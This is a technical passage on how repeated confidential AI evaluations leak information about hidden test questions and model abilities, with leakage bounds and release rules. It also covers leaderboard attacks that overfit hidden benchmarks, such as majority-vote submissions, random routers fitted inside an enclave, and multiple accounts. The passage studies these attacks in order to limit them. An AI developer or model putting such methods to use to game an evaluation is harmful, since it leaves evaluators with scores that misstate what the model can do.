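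The search works because the evaluator sees each answer before setting the next mark. If the evaluator had fixed seven marks in advance, the answers would show only which of eight intervals contains the score, and the leak would be 3 bits. The evaluator would have to fix all hundred marks from 1 to 100 to be sure of finding the exact score. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) generalises this comparison. An observer who plans every test in advance can eventually learn as much as one who adapts, but adapting can shorten the process by a factor as large as the number of different tests available.

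The developer can also search by altering its submission and seeing whether the grade changes, though it cannot move the pass mark. Attacks on public leaderboards work this way.

### Repeating the same test

If chance plays no part, the same model gets the same grades on the same questions, so an observer who has the first release can predict the second exactly. The total leakage therefore stays at 6 bits, although the additive rule allows 12 bits for two rounds and 72 for twelve. In the table for two rounds, every column in which the two releases differ contains only zeros, so the sum of the column maxima is the same as for one round.

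With a model that answers partly at random, however, the grades may vary from run to run. Suppose a model passes with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of any particular sequence with a passes in n runs is:

p^a × (1 − p)^(n − a)

This formula doesn't depend on the order of the passes and fails. Three passes followed by two fails are exactly as likely as any other arrangement of three passes and two fails, whatever the model's true ability, so the order gives no information about that ability. The observer needs only the number of passes. That number can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n, so n runs leak at most log2(n + 1) bits about the model's ability.

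With four grades, the tally records how many 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s there were, so n runs have (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 possible tallies. *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks* (Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini) gives the general count for any number of outcomes and notes that the formula more common in proofs, (n + 1) raised to the number of outcomes, is rather crude. For ten runs with four grades, that formula gives 14,641 tallies, but only 286 are possible.

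| Runs | Pass/fail, additive rule | Pass/fail, tallies | Four grades, additive rule | Four grades, tallies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.7 | 24 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.7 | 200 | 17.4 |

If the developer in the running example submitted one unchanged model twelve times, the grades in each hazard area would leak at most 8.8 bits. The three areas together would leak at most 26.5 bits, compared with 72 under the additive rule. The 26.5-bit limit applies if chance affects the grades in each area independently. If a lucky run tended to improve all three grades at once, the observer would have to tally the 64 combinations of grades instead of each area separately, and the limit would be 44.6 bits.

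Counting the possible tallies still overstates the leakage, because it treats each tally as though some model were certain to produce it. A tally of five passes in ten runs has a probability of at most about 0.25, when the pass rate is one half. If we take each tally's highest probability over all possible pass rates and add these up, we get 4.66 for ten runs, or 2.2 bits instead of 3.5. For 100 runs, the same calculation gives 3.7 bits instead of 6.7.

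### From decryption times to test grades

Cryptographers arrived at the logarithmic bound while studying timing attacks, in which an eavesdropper measures how long a computer takes to decrypt messages and uses the times to work out the secret key. One defence, called blinding, makes the computer perform the slow part on a random message that the attacker doesn't know, so the times vary at random and the attacker can't influence them. Backes and Köpf analysed attackers facing this kind of restriction in 2008, whereas an earlier model had let the attacker choose each message after seeing the previous times. According to Boreale and colleagues, Backes and Köpf grouped sequences of observations by how often each outcome occurs, as in the tally argument above.

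Köpf and Dürmuth (2009) added a second defence, bucketing, which makes every decryption take one of a few predefined lengths of time. Grades from 1 to 4 reduce detailed scores to a few values in the same way. They proved that, with both defences, the leakage is very small for typical keys in RSA, a widely used encryption system. Their proof assumed independent observations of one unchanging key and measured leakage by Shannon entropy.

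Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, still assumed blinding but switched to min-entropy, which avoids the flaw Smith had found in Shannon entropy. Their bounds were also tighter than the earlier ones. They also showed that any public-key system that is secure in the standard sense remains secure against timing attacks if it uses both blinding and bucketing. Smith and Smith (2017) studied repeated independent runs in their own right in *Tight Bounds on Information Leakage from Repeated Independent Runs*. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) covered the timing attacks in a book chapter, *Timing attacks on blinded and bucketed cryptography*.

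In the cryptographic case, blinding guarantees the randomness and keeps the attacker from controlling the inputs. An AI evaluation satisfies the same assumptions only if someone designs it to. A developer who can choose what to submit is closer to the earlier attacker, who could choose each message.

### Where the total stops growing

The tally bound keeps rising with the number of runs, though more and more slowly, but Boreale and colleagues prove a general limit on leakage from independent runs that does not depend on how many there are. They call two values of a secret indistinguishable if their rows in the table are identical, because no number of runs could separate them. After enough runs, the observer knows which group of indistinguishable values contains the secret and guesses the most likely member of that group. If there are K groups, the leakage can never exceed log2(K) bits. If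 the observer began with N equally likely values, the chance of a correct guess approaches K/N.

The table of weak, middling and strong models from the previous section shows how the approach works. Its three rows all differ, so the limit is log2(3), or 1.58 bits. A weak model always gets a 1, a strong model never does, and a middling model gets a 1 half the time. After several runs, the observer should guess "weak" if every grade was a 1, "strong" if none was, and "middling" if there was a mixture. This fails only when a middling model happens to get all 1s or no 1s. The column maxima for n runs add up to:

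3 − 2 × (1/2)^n

One run leaks 1 bit, two leak 1.32 bits in total, three leak 1.46, and ten leak 1.58. Under the additive rule, ten runs could have leaked 10 bits. With an even prior, the chance of a correct guess is 67 percent after one run, 83 percent after two, 92 percent after three, and 99.9 percent after ten. Each additional run halves the remaining chance of error.

The limit can be very low compared with the size of the secret. In one of Boreale and colleagues' examples, the secret is a 1,024-bit RSA key, and the decryption time depends only on how many of the key's bits are 1s. That number has 1,025 possible values, so an attacker can extract at most about 10 of the 1,024 bits, even without bucketing and however many decryptions they time. Similarly, if biology grades depended only on how many of the hidden questions concern viruses, repeated testing could never reveal which viruses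 they concern.

How quickly the leakage reaches its limit depends on the two rows that are hardest to tell apart. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, call the additive bound "weak" for independent runs, because it generally grows without end while the true leakage does not. They prove that the gap between the leakage and its limit shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by a quantity called Chernoff information. For two rows P and Q it is:

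C(P, Q) = −log2 of the smallest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of the sum over all releases y of P(y)^λ × Q(y)^(1−λ)

Two rows that share no possible release have infinite Chernoff information, because one run is enough to tell them apart. Identical rows have zero. In the table of abilities, the smallest value for any pair of rows is 1 bit, which corresponds to the halving described above.

Maximal leakage and Shannon's mutual information approach their limits at the same rate, even though those limits may differ. Rameshwar and Weinberger (2024) found the same rate for the capacity of channels that give a receiver several noisy views of one message. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, extended the result to a broad family of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and leakage under gain functions. Parties therefore cannot get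 a slower rate of accumulation by choosing another measure from this family.

These theorems describe long series of runs and are less useful for a dozen. Wu and colleagues warn that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of runs. An exact calculation is better when the table is small, but *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) shows that the table grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Twelve rounds of three grades have 64^12 possible sequences, or about 4.7 billion trillion. The paper therefore bounds the total leakage using the leakage of each round.

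Two rows may also differ so slightly that the difference hardly matters in practice. Boreale and colleagues describe a program with four possible secrets, two of which have output probabilities that differ by only one in 100,000, so the guaranteed rate at which an observer could tell them apart is tiny. But one of the two has a prior probability of only one in a billion, so the observer can ignore it. After 350 runs, the chance of a wrong guess is close to two in a billion. A slow approach to the limit is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the observer may learn nearly everything of value long before they can distinguish the last few possibilities.

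Designers of privacy systems have sometimes dealt with this by limiting repeats. Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, passes each message through a random chain of users so that a spy in the network can't be sure who sent it. In an example with 20 honest users, the spy detects the true sender with probability 0.468 and each other user with probability 0.028. One run leaks 3.2 bits, and the most that repeated runs can leak is log2(20), or 4.3 bits. If the same person keeps sending, the spy's chance of error falls towards zero, and Boreale and colleagues show that it is below 1 percent after 1,000 runs. Crowds normally prevents such repeats for this reason. It can't always do so on networks of moving devices, because routes break and the sender has to set up new ones. Kawamoto and colleagues use this case to test their bounds.

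### A noisy test run three times

The pass/fail test with 10 percent error shows how much the figures can differ. One run leaks 0.85 bits, so the additive rule allows up to 2.5 bits for three runs. The table below shows the three-run case if the errors are independent.

| Passes in three runs | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.729 |
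| 2 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The last column adds up to 1.944, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum is about 0.96 bits. An observer who starts with even odds and takes a majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent after a single run.

The second run does not help this observer guess correctly more often. If it agrees with the first, the observer becomes more confident but keeps the same guess, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record. The survey asks about this and reverses each answer with probability 1/6 before release. Someone who sees a single "no" can be 5/6 sure that the participant has no record. Someone who sees "no" and then "yes" from two independent releases knows no more than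 before the survey. A further release can undo what an observer has learned in a particular case, although on average it never reduces the leakage.

After twelve runs, the observer guesses correctly 99.97 percent of the time and the leakage is just under 1 bit. The additive rule gives an upper bound of 10.2 bits and the tally count gives 3.7. But a yes/no fact contains only 1 bit, so the parties can use 1 bit as the ceiling without assuming anything about errors. For three runs, the finer calculation lowers that ceiling only to 0.96 bits. The tally count matters more for secrets with many possible values, such as a model's exact pass rate.

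The figure of 0.96 also depends on where the errors come from. If the test goes wrong because the model happened to sample an unusual answer, another run may correct it. But an error that occurs because the fixed questions are unusually easy for this particular model would recur on every run. If all the errors were of this kind, three runs would leak the same 0.85 bits as one. Dependence between errors can also raise the leakage. If at most one of the three runs could go wrong, a majority vote would always be right and the full bit would leak.

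### Conditions for using the smaller figure

To rely on the tally bound, the two parties need a schedule that keeps the model, questions, grading code and pass marks the same in every run. The enclave could enforce this by storing fingerprints of the files and refusing to run if any file has changed. A refusal would count as one of the possible releases. The enclave would also have to draw fresh random numbers that neither party can choose for each run, and erase any memory of earlier runs. Otherwise the runs might not be independent, and the order of the results could carry information.

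The argument fails if each round uses different questions, even if nobody reacts to earlier results. Suppose each of twelve rounds asks one new question and releases whether the model answered correctly. The sequence of results shows which questions the model can answer, so it can leak 12 bits, while the tally bound would give only 3.7. The parties also have to agree beforehand on the number of runs or on a stopping rule.

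The enclave can guarantee the smaller figure more simply by performing all the runs and releasing only the final tally. Twelve pass/fail runs have 13 possible tallies, so the release gives away at most log2(13), or about 3.7 bits. This limit holds even if the errors are related or the questions differ, provided that nothing else leaves the enclave. However, nobody sees a result until the last run has finished. If the parties later agree on another batch, it counts as a new round, and its limit is added to the first.

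The developer in the running example changes its model between rounds, so the tally bound does not apply. Without further restrictions, only the additive bound of 72 bits limits what the developer can learn about the hidden questions.

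## How leakage accumulates over successive model versions

In the running example, each new version overlaps with the last because developers tend to reuse much of their data and many of their methods, and sometimes build a new version by training the old weights further. Earlier grades therefore reveal something about later versions, so the parties can't count each version as a fresh secret. They also can't treat the whole series of versions as one fixed secret and use the tally bound, because the model changes between rounds.

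### One secret for the whole line

A safer method treats the abilities of all twelve versions as one joint secret, and all twelve releases as one long release, or history. An observer may ask any question about these versions, such as how able version 7 is, whether version 9 was weaker than version 8, or how strong an unfinished version 13 will be. The bound for a single release still applies. Each possible history adds at most the observer's original chance of a correct guess, so N possible histories can multiply that chance by at most N, and the whole series leaks at most log2(N) bits about any such question. This holds however similar the versions are, and even if the developer designs version 7 in response to version 6's grade.

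In one hazard area, twelve grades from 1 to 4 have 4^12 = 16,777,216 possible histories, so the ceiling on leakage is 24 bits, the same as under the additive rule. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* proves that such a ceiling is exact when nothing is random. In that paper, the secret is a strategy, a rule for what to do after every possible series of releases. The developer's plan for its twelve submissions is such a strategy, and the worst-case leakage about it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of histories an observer could see.

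If all twelve versions had exactly the same ability, only four noise-free histories could occur, so the series would leak at most 2 bits. A real series of models would probably leak between 2 and 24 bits. The parties can rely on a figure below 24 only if they can establish how similar the versions are or if they change what the enclave releases.

### A test of one version can leak about another

Statisticians faced the problem of related secrets long before AI evaluations. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, someone already knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. They can then work out Turing's height from a table of average heights, even though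 he isn't in the table.

Alvim and colleagues worked out how much can leak in this way. They consider a channel that depends on only one secret, and an observer who cares only about a second secret and knows how the two are related. This knowledge gives no advantage in guessing the second secret before the release, but it can give a large one afterward. However the two secrets are related, the leakage about the second never exceeds the channel's capacity.

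The proof treats the two secrets and the release as a chain, in which the untested secret is linked to the tested one and the release depends on the tested one. The release therefore cannot reveal more about the untested secret than it reveals about the tested one, or than the tested secret itself reveals about the untested one. Suppose versions 7 and 8 are each equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the enclave runs the pass/fail test on only version 7, with a 10 percent error rate.

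| Chance that versions 7 and 8 match | Capacity of the link between them | Leakage about version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the two versions match nine times in ten, an observer who has never seen a result for version 8 can still guess its status correctly 82 percent of the time.

As with maximal leakage, there is always some related secret whose leakage reaches or nearly reaches this upper limit, so the parties can't assume less leakage just because the secret they care about belongs to another version.

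### Resetting the count at each release

Suppose the parties allow each version's results to leak up to 2 bits in one hazard area, and reset the count whenever the developer submits a new version. A rival wants to know which private collection of malicious software the developer trained its models on, and starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. If every version uses the same collection, the results can leak up to 10 bits about it over five versions. Each bit can at most double the rival's chance, so after five versions the limits no longer rule out the rival identifying the collection with certainty.

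When the enclave tests version 8 of a model, the grade also leaks information about version 7, which customers may still be using. The leakage count for version 7 should therefore keep rising after its last test.

Resetting the leakage total for a new version would be justified if that version had nothing relevant in common with the old ones, because the link between them would then have zero capacity. The developer might achieve this by starting again with new data and methods, but a new version number is not evidence of that. Instead of resetting, the parties can keep one running total for the whole line of versions and count facts revealed about any single version toward it.

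The total leakage about the hidden test questions carries over to each new model, because the questions stay the same. Replacing them would help, but if the same people write new questions on the same topics, what leaked about the old ones can also reveal something about the new ones.

Parties who know precisely how the versions depend on one another may be able to justify a lower total. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, study networks in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Suppose a shared secret influences the grade of version 7 and the ability of version 8, and the enclave then grades version 8. Let A be the sum of the column maxima in the table from the shared secret to version 7's grade, and let B be the same sum for the test of version 8. Makur and Singh's bound is:

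leakage ≤ log2 ( A × B − (B − 1) × D )

D is the sum of the smallest entry in each column of the table that links the shared secret jointly to version 7's grade and version 8's ability. It measures how much of the outcome would look the same whatever the secret was. If D is zero, the formula reduces to the additive rule.

Suppose the shared secret is whether a new training method works, with even odds. Version 7's result and version 8's ability each reflect the truth 60 percent of the time, and the test of version 8 is right 60 percent of the time, all independently. Then A and B are both 1.2 and D is 0.8. The additive rule allows 0.53 bits, the new bound allows 0.36, and a full calculation gives 0.26. If all three rates are 90 percent instead, the new bound is 1.62 bits, which is no help because a yes/no fact contains only 1 bit.

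The theorem also requires the second-largest entries in the columns of each table to add up to no more than 1, which rules out many evaluations. Any secret with two values meets this condition. The condition fails when grades have no randomness and many different sets of questions could lead to a 2 and many others to a 3. The second-largest entry in both of those columns is then 1, so the sum is at least 2, though counting histories still works.

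### When change restores secrecy

A new version can also make an observer's knowledge out of date. In *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues (2014) calculated how well observers can guess a secret that changes over time. In their main example, a drug dealer hides a stash in one of eight places and moves it to a random place every four steps. The police watch one place at each step, learn whether the stash is there, and eventually carry out a raid.

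Uncertainty lost through leakage can return when the secret changes. For example, if police must raid at a fixed time, their chance of finding a stash rises while it stays in one place and drops as soon as it moves. Similarly, grades for version 7 would lose much of their value if version 8 differed from it unpredictably.

This protection is weaker against police who can choose when to raid. Suppose they have ruled out three of the eight places, so a raid now would succeed with probability 1/5. If they instead wait until just after the next move and watch one place, they find the stash there with probability 1/8. Otherwise they guess among the remaining seven, which adds another 1/8. Waiting therefore raises their chance of success to 1/4, even though the move makes their earlier observations worthless. Mardziel and colleagues prove that for observers who can choose when to act, a longer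 deadline never reduces the expected gain.

A rival who reads published grades can likewise ignore a series of unremarkable results and act only after one that reveals something useful. Mardziel and colleagues found that a penalty for each observation can limit the gain. If the penalty is c for each observation and 1 for a raid on the wrong place, the police's expected gain cannot exceed 1 − 7c, however long they continue. But a rival faces almost no penalty for reading a published grade.

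### Publishing only the highest grade so far

The parties can reduce the number of possible histories by changing the release rule. Suppose the enclave grades each new version in cyber and publishes the highest grade any version has received so far. Twelve successive versions might produce these results.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
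| Its own grade | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Published grade | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The published grade can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall. Anyone who knows how many times each grade appears can therefore write out the whole series. Here there are two 1s, two 2s, five 3s and three 4s. The number of ways to divide twelve rounds among four grades is:

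(15 × 14 × 13) / 6 = 455

The ceiling is log2(455), or 8.8 bits, instead of 24. Twelve runs of one unchanged model have the same ceiling, because both cases are counted by how often each grade appears. The tally bound required a fixed model and independent runs, but the highest-grade rule requires neither, because the enclave itself removes the other histories. The same limit applies to what the developer can learn about the hidden questions from these grades.

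| Rounds | Every grade published | Highest grade so far: histories | Highest grade so far: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 84 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 24 | 455 | 8.8 |
| 24 | 48 | 2,925 | 11.5 |

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* shows that the contrast between the two ceilings is typical. For noise-free systems with a finite number of internal states, total leakage grows either in proportion to the number of rounds or no faster than its logarithm, and an efficient algorithm can determine which case applies. In one of the paper's examples, two people share a machine, and the first can take control once and give it up once. The second person learns only the start and stop times, so the leakage grows like 2 × log2(n) over n steps. Under the highest-grade rule, the published grades reveal only the three times at which the grade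 first reaches 2, 3 and 4, so the leakage grows like 3 × log2(n).

The enclave has to enforce the rule, because expecting steady improvement does not justify counting only the 455 histories in which the grade never falls. Version 8's grade could drop because it is a smaller, cheaper model or because the developer trained it to refuse more requests. If the enclave published every grade unchanged, all 16,777,216 histories would remain possible and the ceiling would still be 24 bits. Even a rule that allowed one visible fall would permit 44,928 histories, or 15.5 bits. A visible fall may also be especially useful to a rival, since it suggests that the developer has changed course.

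Enforcement requires the enclave to store the highest earlier grade and protect it from tampering. If somebody could reset the stored grade to 1, the next release would show the new version's own grade. The approved code must also keep the enclave from reporting a new version's lower grade elsewhere, for example in an error message.

The rule makes the grades less useful. A published grade of 3 may describe a model that the developer withdrew months ago, and an evaluator can't use it to confirm that a new version is less hazardous. Mistakes also persist. If each version independently has a 10 percent chance of receiving too high a grade, a model line whose true ability never changed has a 72 percent chance of having a published grade that is too high by the twelfth round.

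### What a series reveals about progress

When grades are accurate, the highest-grade rule hides every fall in grade but reveals exactly when the model line first reached each level. A competitor might find those dates more valuable than any single grade. For example, two developers might both have a 4 now, but only the series of grades shows that one took seven rounds to get there from a 2 and the other took two.

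Mardziel and colleagues list several things that an observer of a changing secret might want: its current value, its value at a particular past time, its whole history, or the rule that governs how it changes. Gain functions can express all of these if they score guesses about the whole series rather than one version. Let x be the list of twelve abilities, and let T3(x) be the first round in which ability reaches level 3, with T3(x) = "never" if it doesn't. An observer who wants the date of that crossing has the gain function:

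g(w, x) = 1 if w = T3(x), and 0 otherwise

The question of when the line reached level 3 has thirteen possible answers. If they are equally likely, an observer who sees no results guesses correctly one time in thirteen. An observer who learns only whether the line had reached level 3 by round 6 guesses correctly two times in thirteen, and one who sees accurate grades for the whole series is always right. The full series therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by thirteen, a leak of 3.7 bits about the date alone.

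The rate of progress needs two dates. If T2 and T4 are the first rounds at levels 2 and 4, an observer who is content to be within one round has:

g(w, x) = 1 if w is within 1 of T4(x) − T2(x), and 0 otherwise

The gain here is 0 for a model line that never reaches level 4. A single grade shows at most what level the line has reached, but this gain function rewards knowing how long it took to get there.

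In another example from Mardziel and colleagues, the pattern of change reveals a fact that no single observation could. A city has five buildings with 24 floors each, and each of 24 gangs owns a different floor, the same one in every building. One gang has a stash, which it moves from building to building in an order that no other gang uses. The police can sometimes see which building holds the stash but never which floor. If the stash stayed in one building, they would have only a 1 in 24 chance of choosing the right floor, however long they watched. But each move reveals part of the route, and the route identifies the gang and therefore the floor.

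Frequent moves make the police's task easier. If the police never missed an observation, they would need four observations when the gang moved at every step, and twenty when it moved every five steps. These figures are for an invented city, and a line of AI models doesn't follow a known list of routes. Still, if a developer improves its models at a regular pace, observers can extrapolate from the pattern, and each new version gives them more data. A rival could use the pattern to estimate the ability of version 13 before the enclave has tested it. Under the highest-grade rule, the first twelve releases can multiply the rival's chance of guessing that ability by at most 455, but this limit gives no protection if the ability has only four possible values.

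## Experiments on what scores reveal about hidden test questions

The limits on leakage are upper bounds, and a real observer may learn far less. Machine-learning competitions show how much people can extract in practice. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the organiser publishes the questions but hides the answers. Participants can submit answers many times, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. When the competition closes, a second set of hidden answers, not used for the leaderboard, determines the winner.

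A submission overfits the first set if it scores better there than it would on fresh questions of the same kind. The same can happen in a confidential AI evaluation. If a developer has fitted its model to the test, the scores no longer measure the model's real abilities, even if the developer never learns any of the hidden questions.

### Fitting a test by majority vote

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker repeatedly submits random answers to the same yes/no questions and keeps each set of answers that gets more than half right. For the final submission, the attacker answers each question with the most common answer among the kept sets.

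| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden answers* | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Submission 1 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Submission 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Submission 3 (discarded) | no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Submission 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Majority of 1, 2 and 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no | 4 |

With 1,000 questions, a random submission typically scores about 1.6 percentage points above or below 50 percent by luck. The submissions that score above 50 percent are right on about 51.3 percent of the questions on average. When many of them are combined by majority vote, these small advantages add up and the random errors mostly cancel out. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n questions, the final score beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

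Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran a slightly more efficient version of this attack. If a random submission scores below half, reversing all its answers produces one that scores above half, so the attacker can use every submission. On a test with 1,000 hidden answers, the attacker's score rose from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79 percent that a standard approximation predicts.

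Blum and Hardt's simulation had 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard score. The score kept improving as submissions accumulated, but on the other 8,000 questions the final answers were no better than coin tosses. Rounding the scores more coarsely did not stop the attack, which works as long as each score is accurate to within 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle was publishing scores to five decimal places. In Zheng's version, the attacker only needs to know whether each submission scored above half.

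*The Leaderboard Problem*, a published notebook of code, applies the attack to the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million Kaggle competition on predicting hospital stays that ran from 2011 to 2013. The test had 70,943 cases, about 21,300 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The real answers were unavailable, so the code generates artificial ones that fit two benchmark scores Kaggle had published. The simulated attacker starts by mixing two mediocre entries at random, case by case, instead of using coin tosses. With about 700 submissions, it rose from 146th place to sixth. That number of submissions was realistic, since one real team had made 671. The exact places depend on the artificial answers.

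Showing only ranks instead of scores may not protect the hidden answers. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who submits random answers from the first account, then submits the same answers with one changed from the second. If the leaderboard ranks even the smallest differences exactly, the account that ranks higher has the right answer to that question. The attacker keeps that answer and moves on to the next question, so recovering all the answers takes about one submission per question.

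A developer limited to twelve rounds gains much less. If it made twelve random submissions and learned only whether each scored above half, its combined answers would be about 53 percent correct on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. On a test of 100 questions, they would be 61 percent correct, so even a short series of rounds puts a small test at risk.

### Reporting only clear records

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best. With a step of one percentage point, a series of submissions might look like this:

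| Submission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True test score | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| Published score | 70 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 73 |

Like the rule of publishing only the highest grade so far, this works by limiting the number of possible histories. Blum and Hardt count the histories by recording when each rise occurred and what the new score was. For a step of η (as a fraction of the full score) and t submissions, they show that the error exceeds ε + η with a probability of at most:

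exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4t/η) + 1 )

The error here is the difference between the published score and the best true accuracy of any submission so far. A larger step allows fewer histories but makes the published score less precise. With the best step size, the error after k submissions is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so going from a thousand submissions to a million raises it by at most 26 percent. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase raises the error that an attacker can cause about 32-fold, unless the error reaches its maximum first. Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about 1,000 questions for a precision of 10 percentage points and about a million for a precision of one point. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2),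 even if the participant plans every submission in advance. They leave open the gap between this rate and the Ladder's.

In the simulation with 4,000 questions, the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that luck alone would explain, even though Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to use only record-setting submissions. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so k random submissions produce only about log k records for the attacker to combine. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's system, with a few swaps among the top ten.

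The guarantee assumes each participant has only one account. Zheng shows that with M accounts, the error bound grows like the cube root of M. If every submission comes from a new account, each one counts as a first attempt and the Ladder gives no protection. A developer could get the same effect in a confidential evaluation by registering each variant as a separate product. Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that chooses its own step size, but Zheng found a way to exploit it, so the parties would be safer agreeing on a fixed step.

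### Several criteria at once

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees which submission is best, but modern evaluations often measure several things. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied what happens when users can weigh the criteria as they like. In their setting, a developer submits a model in each round and a user chooses a weighting, such as 70 percent for coding and 30 percent for translation. The evaluator reports only the best weighted score among all the models submitted so far. Both the developer and the user may base their choices on earlier reports.

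With several weightings, many more models can set a record. The scores below are adapted from an example of theirs.

| Model | Coding | Translation | Equal weights | Translation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

Model 3 would change nothing on a leaderboard with equal weights, but a user who cares only about translation would see the best score rise from 60 to 90. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each model beats all its predecessors by a set margin under some weighting. It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

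The main theorem describes how many questions a test needs for every report to stay accurate over k submissions, given a fixed error and a fixed chance of failure. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the required test size grows like log k, as it would without adaptation. Once the number of criteria exceeds some constant times log k, the required size grows like √k, the same rate needed to publish an accurate score for every submission. For 32,768 submissions, the base-2 logarithm is 15 and the square root is 181. These numbers describe rates of growth, and the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the number of criteria at which a particular test becomes unsafe.

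To prove that the larger test is necessary, Allouah and Duchi arrange the models so that each is the best under its own weighting, and make each model's score depend slightly on some property of the hidden questions. Every report then reveals the value of that property in this set of questions, whereas a leaderboard with one score reveals it only when a model sets a new record. The same rate of growth applies even if the evaluator names only the best model. The developer can submit two models at a time, see which one wins, and find the hidden value by repeated halving, much as an evaluator with a movable pass mark can find an exact score.

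A matching defence, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a new model's scores only if they beat the earlier models' scores by a clear margin under some weighting of the criteria, and adds random noise to the scores it keeps. But the number of possible records grows so quickly with the number of criteria that the defence also needs a much larger test.

If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the √k growth does not apply until there are about as many criteria as submissions. One example would be publishing the highest grade so far separately for cyber, biology and autonomy. Publishing all three grades of every version is riskier, because readers can combine them with any weights they choose. Over twelve rounds the difference in growth hardly matters, since √12 is only about 3.5.

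Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, LiveBench, HELM Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used a separate portion of each benchmark to select two models with complementary strengths. They built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models according to a random rule. After all the random routers had received feedback, a final router sent each question to the model that most of the retained rules assigned it to.

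The attacker in this version doesn't need to see the questions. A rule can use the text of any incoming question to make an effectively random choice between two options, for instance by hashing the text and checking whether the result is odd or even. A developer could therefore put such routers into a secure enclave and fit them to questions it has never read.

The experiment compared two restricted forms of feedback. One released a router's overall score only if it was a new record. The other released a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials per benchmark, each with a different split of the questions into a set used to score the attacker's submissions and a held-out set.

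| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap, many criteria | Gap, one score | False winners, many criteria | False winners, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
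| *Average* | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

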